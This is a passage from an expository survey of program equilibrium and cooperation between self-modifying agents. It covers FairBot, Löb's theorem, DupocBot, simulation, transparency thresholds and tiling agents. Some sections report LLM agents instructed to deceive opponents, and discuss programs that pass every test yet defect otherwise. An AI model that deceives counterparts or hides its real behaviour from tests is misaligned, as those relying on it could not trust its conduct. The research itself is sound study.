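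4. Steps 2 and 3 together give ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, with A ∧ B in place of P, ⊢ A ∧ B.

So there are proofs of both A and B, each FairBot finds the one it needs, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose that ⊢ □P → P. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that is provably equivalent to □Ψ → P, or "if Ψ is provable, then P".

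1. If Ψ is provable, then □Ψ → P is provable too, because it is equivalent to Ψ. The axioms can also verify any given proof of Ψ, so □Ψ is provable. P follows from these two, so it is provable as well. The axioms can carry out this reasoning themselves, which gives ⊢ □Ψ → □P.
2. We supposed that ⊢ □P → P, so ⊢ □Ψ → P.
3. That is equivalent to Ψ, so ⊢ Ψ.
4. The axioms can verify this proof of Ψ, so ⊢ □Ψ. With step 2, this gives ⊢ P.

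Two FairBots cooperate because cooperation is the move that requires a proof, not because they are generous. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks more generous, CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Yet two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

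Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, but proving that they are in equilibrium requires a separate check that neither player gains by deviating, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out. If a player switches to a program that defects against FairBot, FairBot can't prove from sound axioms that the program cooperates, so it defects too, and the player gets 1 instead of 2.

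FairBot doesn't need its partner to have the same source code. Barasz and colleagues show that two versions written in different programming languages will cooperate. Versions that use different axioms will also cooperate, as long as the axioms have enough in common for the argument above to work.

### Searching for proofs with a limit

No computer could run FairBot as defined, because no procedure can always determine whether a statement has a proof. Critch solved this by having the program look only for proofs of up to k characters. Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot.

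The limit on proof length can change the outcome. A CupodBot that searches proofs of up to ten characters can't prove that a constant defector will defect, because even that proof is longer than ten characters, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

For DupocBot, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length. Suppose the axioms prove that, for every number k above some threshold, a statement P(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then P(k) is provable for every k above some other threshold. If P(k) is "two DupocBots with limit k cooperate", the condition holds, because a short enough proof of P(k) would make both programs cooperate. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate if k is large enough. The proof they need fits within the limit because it can refer to k by writing out its digits, and even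 a number with a hundred digits takes only a hundred characters to write.

Finding the proof may still take a very long time. If a program tries every possible string in turn, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't affect the result, so two DupocBots that tried the right proof first would cooperate within a fraction of a second. In 2022 they left open how to build DupocBots that cooperate on an ordinary computer using a general search method, and how much the two programs could differ.

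DupocBot also needs a short proof that its opponent will cooperate. If the opponent's code is too complicated for such a proof to exist, DupocBot defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. This gives a CDT agent a reason to hesitate before installing it. Compared with constant defection, FairBot gets 1 more if the twin also runs FairBot, 1 less if the twin always cooperates, and the same if the twin always defects. If these are the only possibilities, the agent should install FairBot only if it thinks its twin is more likely to run FairBot than to always cooperate.

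Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this loss. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and no opponent can exploit it.

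The test involving DefectBot requires stronger axioms than Peano arithmetic. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, one must show that Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. The proof therefore has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Peano arithmetic can't prove unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot adds this assumption as an extra axiom for the test.

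The agents in this problem care only about their own payoffs, so they have no reason to cooperate with a program that always cooperates unless some other program would punish them for exploiting it. Some people may feel that an agent ought to cooperate anyway. LaVictoire and colleagues respond with the example of a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't, and with suitable payoffs this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by going out and infecting their friends.

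Whether DupocBot or PrudentBot is the better program depends on which opponents the agent expects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* includes a program called TitForTatBot, which checks how its opponent treats an unconditional cooperator and then makes the same move. It cooperates with DupocBot but defects against PrudentBot. With the standard payoffs, DupocBot gets 2 against TitForTatBot and PrudentBot gets 1, whereas against an unconditional cooperator DupocBot gets 2 and PrudentBot gets 3. Barasz and colleagues looked for a useful definition of an optimal program among those that act on proofs about their opponents, and ran into several obstacles. Self-modifying agents therefore seem unlikely to all arrive at one best program by reasoning alone.

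### Running the other program

An agent can also find out what the other program does by running it. But if both agents simply run each other's programs, neither ever finishes, because each simulation starts another.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program called ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's program playing against it and copies the resulting move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of them cooperates outright. Each earlier program in the chain then copies the move of the program it simulated, so both players cooperate. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

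Randomness makes the program slightly exploitable. With ε at 5%, a constant defector gets 3 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.1, well below the 2 it would get by cooperating. With the standard payoffs, defecting earns more than cooperating only when ε is above a half.

Simulation gets harder with more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that a program that simulates two others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. With ε at 5%, that is 1.9, so the simulations multiply and may never end. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds of simulation to run. Each simulated program then has fewer rounds left than the program that started it, so the simulations must stop. With a shared sequence, such programs can achieve almost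 all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can achieve them all without a shared sequence.

The table below compares what the programs need and what they earn with the standard payoffs, assuming no limit on proof length.

| Program | What it needs to know or do | Payoff against an exact copy | Payoff against a reworded copy | Payoff against an unconditional cooperator |
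|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Read the other program's exact text | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| FairBot | Prove how the other program will act | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | Prove this, and how the other program treats a defector | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | Run the other program | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Comparing texts takes the least work, but an agent can't learn anything about an unfamiliar program that way. Proofs work for unfamiliar programs only if their behaviour is simple enough to prove. Simulation works even for programs too complicated to prove anything about, as long as the agent can run them and they eventually stop.

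Programs that rely on different methods can still cooperate with each other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves this for DupocBot, ε-grounded FairBot, a slightly modified PrudentBot, and a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot must be modified to accept proof that its opponent will probably defect against DefectBot, rather than requiring proof that it certainly will.

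DupocBot and ε-grounded FairBot show why this works. If there were a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot would cooperate, and ε-grounded FairBot would copy that move. So if the statement "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates" is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the statement is provable.

Because these four programs are compatible with one another, self-modifying agents could cooperate without all adopting the same one. CliqueBot isn't compatible with any of the four. But researchers designed the four compatible programs to bring about cooperation in this game, so their compatibility doesn't show that agents left to themselves would choose one of them.

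### Failed searches

DupocBot exploits CupodBot, getting 3 while CupodBot gets 0 under the standard payoffs. Critch and colleagues conjectured that this exploitation occurs for large k but couldn't prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves it for every k, using a particular set of axioms.

The proof relies on the fact that CupodBot is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. Critch and colleagues had considered this argument, but the swap didn't extend to the part of each program that checks proofs. The 2026 paper uses axioms that treat the names of the two moves alike, so swapping the names turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. When DupocBot and CupodBot meet, if one program's search succeeds, so does the other's, and they therefore make opposite moves. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so it must be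 the one that defects.

CupodBot can read all of DupocBot's code, but it still cooperates when DupocBot is going to defect, because there is no proof of the defection within CupodBot's limit.

The paper's results come with a formalisation in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The formalisation is about 159,000 lines long and settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself.

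The formalisation also corrects a mistake by Critch and colleagues. They had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and had said that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. In fact, for large enough k, it defects against every program. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program defects would also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", which would make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. FDT faces a similar difficulty, because using it involves working out what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it doesn't give.

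The outcomes of the nine unsettled pairings depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search fails. For any number n, the axioms are enough to prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction, since there are only finitely many proofs to check. But nobody knows whether this can be proved in only about n symbols.

PrudentBot's behaviour depends on this too. The paper considers a version that searches for both of its proofs with the same limit, k. Before it cooperates with its copy, it must prove within k symbols that the copy defects against DefectBot, which requires proving that the copy's own search of up to k symbols fails. If such a short proof exists, two of these PrudentBots cooperate. Otherwise, they defect. Showing that the proof exists would answer the open question about contradictions.

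Barasz and colleagues said that all their theorems would hold for limited searches "with the right parameters". This could still be true if PrudentBot had a much higher limit for the test involving DefectBot. But with a single limit, it isn't known whether PrudentBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

### When mutual defection is the only equilibrium

Mutual defection remains a program equilibrium even when the code is fully visible. If one player submits DefectBot, the other can't get more than 1 whatever it submits, so it may as well submit DefectBot too. But either player could switch to FairBot and still get 1, and if both switched, each would get 2. Whether agents that adjust their programs would leave this equilibrium depends on how they adjust them.

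LaVictoire and colleagues conclude that their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. They consider their most artificial assumption to be that the agents exchange source code with perfect reliability.

A theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* gives a condition under which cooperation fails when transparency is incomplete. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program it might submit, any information it might receive about its opponent, and any move, there is a program that looks the same to the opponent and makes that move. If both players have undetectable deviations and don't choose their programs at random, the only outcomes of program equilibria are the equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

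Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and both cooperate. One player could replace its program with one that looks the same but defects. The other program would receive the same information as before, so it would still cooperate, and the player who switched would get 3 instead of 2. The original programs were therefore not in equilibrium.

If even one player in the prisoner's dilemma can deviate undetectably, both must defect in any equilibrium. The player that can do this must defect because it would otherwise gain by switching to defection unnoticed. The other player would get 0 by cooperating with a defector, but could guarantee itself at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, which always defects, so it must defect too. An agent whose own code is completely open therefore can't secure cooperation with a twin that can hide what it will do.

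How much of the code is visible matters less than whether the visible part determines the move. Suppose each twin can read all of the other's program except a hidden switch that reverses its final move. Every program then has a counterpart that looks identical but makes the opposite move, so the twins can't sustain cooperation despite seeing almost all the code. By contrast, a single truthful bit could be enough. Suppose each program receives a 1 if the other would cooperate on receiving a 1, and a 0 otherwise. Two programs that cooperate only on receiving a 1 will then cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching, because any program that defects on receiving a 1 causes the other to receive a 0 and defect.

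The same point applies to agents that test each other's programs instead of reading the code. If an agent sees only how its twin's program responds to certain test inputs, the twin can install a program that passes every test and defects on any other input. Testing can support cooperation only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

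## Do agents that adjust their own programs actually reach cooperation?

Agents that adjust their own programs usually reach cooperation if a suitable conditional program is already available, but seldom do if they have to discover one. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both program equilibria, so agents might drift to either. Researchers have therefore simulated the adjustment process. In some simulations, successful programs spread through a population, and in others, each agent makes small changes to its own program that raise its payoff.

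With the standard payoffs, an agent that cooperates with probability x expects a payoff of 1 − x + 2y if the other player cooperates with probability y. The agent therefore gains by cooperating more often only if this raises the other player's probability of cooperating by more than half as much as the agent's own.

### A population of eight programs

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* studies eight programs under replicator dynamics. CooperateBot always cooperates, DefectBot always defects, and DupocBot and CupodBot search for proofs. The other four, including TitForTatBot, run their opponent against simple test programs and respond to how the opponent plays.

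Two players each pick one of these programs, possibly at random. Their game has 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which one can build all the other equilibria by mixing. In 16 of them both players always cooperate, and in four both always defect. In the last, each player picks at random among CooperateBot and two of the testing programs, and both cooperate in 11 games out of 18.

The researchers then drew 1,000 starting populations at random and ran the dynamics on each. Every population ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot survived together, and DupocBot's final share was never below 15%.

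A lone agent can't gain by leaving mutual defection, but a small group can. With the standard payoffs, if a share s of the population runs DupocBot and everyone else always defects, DupocBots average 1 + s per game and defectors average 1, so DupocBot spreads. A program meets itself more often as it becomes more common, even if no agent reasons about this.

CooperateBot survives because DupocBot keeps the defectors out. In a population made up only of these two programs, a newly arrived defector would get 3 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each DupocBot. With the standard payoffs, it would beat the residents' average of 2 as soon as CooperateBots made up more than half the population. (The study's own payoffs allow up to two thirds.)

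All 1,000 populations also reached full cooperation with a different library of seven programs, which left out CupodBot. With a ten-program library, 97.5% did. That library includes DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except DupocBot, so defectors profit from it and DupocBot doesn't. In a few populations DupocBot became very rare, and then it could recover only slowly, because it gained only from meeting itself. All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation with a twelve-program library, which adds another program that cooperates based on a proof and that DupocTrollBot cooperates with.

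The figures above assume that there is no short proof that a search has failed, but this is an open question. If such proofs do exist, two pairings among the eight programs have different outcomes, and 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation.

DupocBot's presence matters much more. If we remove it from the eight programs, DefectBot can invade a population of CooperateBots. If the population also contains any TitForTatBots, it can be invaded by OBot, which cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. None of the remaining pairings gives a fully cooperative equilibrium. These simulations therefore show populations adopting a good program that the researchers had supplied.

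### How much transparency is enough?

The same study also blurs what each program can see. Instead of its opponent's code, a program receives a belief, which gives a probability to each of the eight programs and puts the most weight on those that resemble the real opponent. Two numbers describe the setting:

- Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes on average. At 0 a program learns nothing, and at 1 it knows exactly which program it faces.
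- Caution is the probability that a program requires before it cooperates. At 0.8, it cooperates only if its belief gives at least 80% to opponents with which it would cooperate if it could identify them.

At a caution of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection and every simulated population ended there, but at a transparency of 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every population reached it. Eight equally likely programs give 3 bits of uncertainty about the opponent. A transparency of 0.48 reduces that to about 1.56 bits, roughly the uncertainty among three equally likely programs.

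The jump is probably so sharp because beliefs change gradually with transparency, but a program keeps defecting until its belief reaches 80% and then switches at once. Some switches also change what other programs earn.

The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation appeared. The researchers measured resemblance in two ways, by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently and by counting the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's.

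| Caution | Resemblance in behaviour | Resemblance in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The result in the last row occurs because every belief assigns a little probability to every program until transparency is complete. Until then, a program that requires certainty can't get it.

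These thresholds come from one library in which every program has the same caution and can't adjust it. In three narrow ranges of low transparency, all with resemblance in behaviour, populations cycled without settling and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time. If short proofs of failed searches exist, the higher levels of caution no longer have a single threshold, and cooperation appears, disappears and returns as transparency rises. The general pattern, that more cautious programs need to know more about each other, seems safer to rely on than any particular number.

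### Improving a program in small steps

An agent might adjust its program gradually instead of replacing it. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) give each player one adjustable number, a for the first player and b for the second. The first cooperates with probability σ(a + γb) and the second with probability σ(b + γa), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly each program responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, each player's probability of cooperating depends only on its own number.

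Each player repeatedly changes its number slightly in whichever direction raises its own payoff, treating the other's number as fixed. This method, called gradient ascent, is close to what a CDT agent would do if it could only rewrite itself a little at a time.

Suppose both players are equally likely to cooperate. A nudge that raises one player's chance of cooperating by a small amount δ then raises the other's by about γδ. With the standard payoffs, the player loses δ and gains 2γδ, so it moves towards cooperation if γ is above 0.5. For players that start out cooperating half the time, Todorov and colleagues prove a general version, in which the coupling must exceed:

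γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

The numerator adds up what a player gives up by cooperating, which is T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector. The denominator adds up what a player gains when the other switches to cooperating, which is R − S if the player cooperates and T − P if the player defects. With the standard payoffs, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. The threshold is the same for twins under EDT. But here the link between the players is causal, because the other program reads the agent's number, so a CDT agent can act on it too.

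Todorov and colleagues tried 100 values of the coupling in four games, with 20 starting points for each value. In each game, players switched from defection to cooperation very close to the predicted value, which was 3/7 for the main version of the prisoner's dilemma.

But the formula applies only near the starting point. If one player cooperates half the time and the other 90% of the time, a small change by the first hardly affects how often the second cooperates, because the S-shaped curve is flatter near 90%. With the standard payoffs, the coupling would then have to exceed about 1.4 for the first player to gain by cooperating more.

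Players can also arrive at a cooperative outcome that isn't an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues keep each number between −5 and 5 and ask whether a player would gain by leaving the corner where both numbers are 5. It would not with a coupling of 1.5, but it would with 0.7, even though 0.7 is above the threshold. With the standard payoffs, for example, a player that dropped from 5 to −4.7 would cooperate only 23% of the time, while the other would still cooperate about 85% of the time. The first player would get 2.46 instead of 2. Gradient ascent never finds this move, because a small decrease in the number lowers the player's payoff. An agent that can make large changes to itself in one step could find it, so greater freedom to self-modify can undo cooperation that small steps would have preserved.

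The researchers fixed the coupling in advance in these experiments. In others, they let players learn it using a small neural network, with one coefficient for how strongly a program responds to its own number and another for how strongly it responds to the other player's. Players reached high payoffs when the second coefficient started at 1.5 times the first, but they did not reliably find cooperation when both started at zero, even though the network could represent it.

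A likely reason is that when a player makes its program more responsive, only its own move changes at first. The player benefits later, if the other player adjusts to having its cooperation returned. Gradient ascent treats the other player as fixed, so it doesn't account for that benefit.

### Seeing only how similar the other program is

Agents can rarely read each other's entire code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) considers a setting where each program receives only one number, a noisy measure of how different the two programs are.

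In the simplest example, each player picks a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference between the players is no greater than that threshold. This difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. If one player then lowers its threshold by a small amount d, it cooperates with probability 1 − 2d, because its threshold is lower and the gap is wider. The other player faces only the wider gap, so it cooperates with probability 1 − d. With the standard payoffs, the first player gains 2d by defecting more often and loses 2d because the other player also defects more often, so it breaks even.

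Mutual cooperation is therefore barely an equilibrium here. It becomes a firmer one if the other player's cooperation is worth more than 2. If the noise follows a normal distribution instead, then with the standard payoffs even the best equilibrium of this kind has each player cooperating only half the time, for a payoff of 1.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that programs given only a number for how different they are can sustain the same range of outcomes as programs that read each other's full code, provided the measure of difference is suitable. The measure in their proof is crude: it equals 0 if the players submit one designated pair of programs and 1 otherwise, so it works more like a password than a measure of similarity. It can even support an unequal outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates two thirds of the time.

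Another of their theorems excludes such deals under more natural measures, which treat the players alike, are lowest for exact copies, and reveal little about very different programs. With such a measure, in games like the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. This is roughly because a player that was doing worse could submit a copy of the other's program.

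Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether learning leads to these equilibria by training pairs of neural networks on a harder version of the dilemma, in which cooperating and defecting each meant approximating a different complicated function. Each network received −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The two networks took turns improving their response to each other. The 26 pairs started from random points and generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26.

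In 28 further runs, each network first trained against copies of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught it to cooperate with similar programs and defect against different ones. The pairs then trained against each other as before, and 26 of the 28 settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77.

Oesterheld and colleagues call the difficulty a bootstrapping problem. Cooperating with similar programs is the best response to an opponent that does the same. But if the opponent doesn't yet behave that way, any program that defects is a best response, and nothing pushes a network towards conditional cooperation. They report that a 2020 study by Hutter found the same failure among programs that read each other's code. Hutter's programs did learn to cooperate with methods that account for how an agent's changes affect its opponent's learning.

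The networks needed the practice phase to learn the step they couldn't find on their own, and they still unlearned part of it once they trained against each other. This gives some reason to think that cooperation can survive selfish adjustment, but much less reason to think that selfish adjustment produces it.

### Language models with scores and source code

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how nine language models responded to similarity scores in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The models chose moves but did not rewrite their own programs. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine defected almost every time. The researchers then stated scores between 0% and 100% and sampled each model ten times at each score. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between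 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80% but returned to defecting at higher scores.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest. They often cited their own payoff and hardly ever the total for both players. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose.

Kundu and colleagues also turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. Each player assumes that if it changes its strategy, the other will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. If b is 0, this is ordinary game theory, and if b is 1, the players treat each other as exact copies. With the standard payoffs, mutual defection is an equilibrium when b is at most a half, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when b is at least a half.

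However, a stated score is not the same as a real link between two choices. Two of the models responded even to scores that were random noise. Such a model may cooperate with an opponent whose choice is unrelated to its own.

Language models can also rewrite programs, which is closer to self-modification. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had a model write a new program in each of ten stages, after reading its opponent's program from the previous stage. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often but did not substantially outscore their opponents.

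Each program played ten rounds of the dilemma, though, and repetition lets players reward and punish each other without reading any code, so the experiment is weak evidence about one-shot games. It may be more informative about transparency. In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models whether each of 239 programs would keep cooperating for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right about 88% of the time, so even with complete access to the code, it sometimes mispredicted fairly simple behaviour.

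### When preferences evolve instead of programs

Economists have studied a similar question since the early 1990s. In their models, people act on their preferences, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Someone might enjoy cooperating even though it costs them money, while selfish people pursue only their own material payoffs. Whether selfish preferences win out depends largely on whether people can see one another's preferences.

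Suppose everyone is selfish and defects, and people can see each other's preferences. A few newcomers then arrive who defect against the incumbents but cooperate with one another, which economists call a secret handshake. The newcomers get a payoff of 1 against incumbents, like everyone else, and 2 among themselves, so they spread. If preferences are invisible, newcomers can't direct their cooperation at each other, and selfish people do better by defecting against them.

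Mutual defection may be unstable even if agents only sometimes see each other's preferences. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extend earlier work by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya and give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable whenever players have any positive probability of observing each other's preferences. To see how this can happen with the standard payoffs, suppose each newcomer cooperates only when it recognises another newcomer, which it does independently with probability p. When two newcomers meet, each expects 1 − p + 2p = 1 + p, which is more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, however small p is.

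Even if defection is unstable, cooperation may not be stable, because a mimic could display a preference for cooperating and then defect. In Heller and Mohlin (2019), *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, the ability to deceive evolves alongside preferences, and greater sophistication is costly. They find that, under mild conditions, the outcome with the highest total payoff is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. The effective cost is the cost of extra sophistication divided by the chance that it fools a naive opponent, at the level of sophistication where this ratio is lowest.

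With the standard payoffs, the gain from defecting against a cooperator is 1. Suppose an extra level of sophistication lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3. If it fools others 20% of the time, the ratio of that loss to the expected gain is 1.5, and deception isn't worthwhile. If it works 40% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.75 and mimics can invade. The same applies to programs that read code, because an agent could put effort into code that looks cooperative.

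Cooperation can also survive when players can't see each other's preferences, if similar people tend to meet. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a 2013 result by Alger and Weibull about people who care partly about their own payoff and partly about what they would get if the other player acted as they do. Evolution favours giving this second concern a weight equal to the degree to which similar people meet each other. With the standard payoffs, such a person cooperates if the weight is above a half.

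Wang and Wu model people who choose their partners rather than being assigned them. Purely selfish preferences can then fail, because selfish people may get stuck in poor outcomes with each other. Preferences for the highest total payoff can also fail, because people who hold them accept bad deals. One preference that does well, even when people can't see each other's preferences, is to value only interactions with one's own kind and, within those, to want the highest total payoff. Partner choice brings people with this preference together. An agent facing its copy can't choose its partner, but it doesn't need to, because it is already matched with its own kind.

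### Learning from rewards

Many learning algorithms don't reason about their own decision theory. A value-based reinforcement learner, for example, estimates each action's reward and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study such learners where rewards may depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions, as they do when a predictor is involved. They prove that the learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy.

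This works against cooperation between twins. Suppose a learner's opponent always runs the learner's current policy but makes its own random choices. Cooperating every time is not ratifiable, because a player whose twin always cooperates would get 3 by defecting. The learner will discover this when it occasionally tries defecting while its twin cooperates. Its estimates will then match a CDT agent's calculations, in which defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating.

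This result depends on the twins making their random choices independently. If they shared every random number, they would always experiment together, and the learner would only see rewards of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it would learn to cooperate. The same algorithm can therefore behave like CDT or like EDT, depending on whether it experiments independently of its twin.

Some learners never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some cases a learner normally can't converge to it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats such results as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of learning the value of each action as though the environment were fixed.

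An agent's behaviour may also depend on the decision theory of whoever sets its rewards. Oesterheld (2019) analyses agents that try to maximise a score that an overseer assigns based on the expected value of their actions. Both the agent's decision theory and the overseer's then guide the agent, and the situation determines which one describes its behaviour. An overseer who used EDT would score cooperating with a twin higher than defecting, while one who used CDT would do the reverse.

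### Racing to commit first

Agents that aren't exact twins have a further problem, because each may try to commit to a program before the other does. Suppose the first agent publishes a program that cooperates 51% of the time with opponents that always cooperate, and defects against everyone else. A second agent that reads this program and takes it as fixed can get 1.02 by always cooperating, or at most 1 otherwise, so it always cooperates and the first agent gets 2.49.

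Each agent would like to commit first and has a reason to do so before finding out what the other has done. If both publish the greedy program, both defect and get 1, because neither always cooperates. Economists have long recognised the value of such commitments. Heller and Mohlin credit Thomas Schelling and Robert Frank with the idea that unselfish preferences can benefit those who hold them, because they work as a commitment once others see them. An agent could protect itself by refusing all unequal deals, but that policy deters a greedy opponent only if the opponent learns of it before committing.

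Exact twins are better placed, at least if they treat their choices of program as linked. The greedy program gets only 1 against its own copy, so a twin that expects the other to publish the same program it does will prefer one that shares equally. Agents that are only similar can't assume their choices will match, and each may hope that the other will give way.

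## What changes when the agent treats itself as part of the world?

Agents that predict their own actions as well as the rest of the world can learn to cooperate with their copies if they use evidential decision theory (EDT) and start out assigning a high enough probability to facing a copy. Such cooperation is hard to get in standard models of rational agents, because these models treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on.

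### Agents inside and outside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can study and alter herself, and the world may contain copies of her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents in Emmy's position embedded.

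The best-known theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

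AIXI can't represent the rewrite at t=1 because, when it evaluates an act, it assumes that the same maximising rule will choose all its later acts. Copies cause a different problem. AIXI treats the world as a function that takes its act as input and returns an outcome. If the world contains a copy of the agent, the same program both supplies the input and runs inside the function. The model doesn't specify whether a different act would change only the input or also what the copy does, so someone has to decide. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a question of where to draw the boundary around "yourself".

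An embedded agent may also be able to work out its choice before making it, which can make its comparison of the options unreliable. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

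Given enough time to search for proofs, this agent always takes the $5. Suppose there were a proof that if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. The agent would find the proof and take the $5. The first claim would then be true, and so would the second, because formal logic counts an if-then claim as true when its "if" part is false. So the whole statement is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The same quirk of formal logic made one of Critch and colleagues' programs defect against every opponent.

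### Why a proof-based agent cannot trust its successor

An agent that rewrites itself has to decide whether to trust what it will become. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents, which in turn approve building others, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the act will achieve its goal, G. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.

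1. The successor will perform an act b only if it finds a proof that b achieves G.
2. The agent doesn't know which acts these will be. If it could work them all out now, it would have little need of a successor.
3. It must therefore prove, for every b, that if there is a proof that b achieves G, then b does achieve G.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove this for a particular b only if they also prove that b achieves G.

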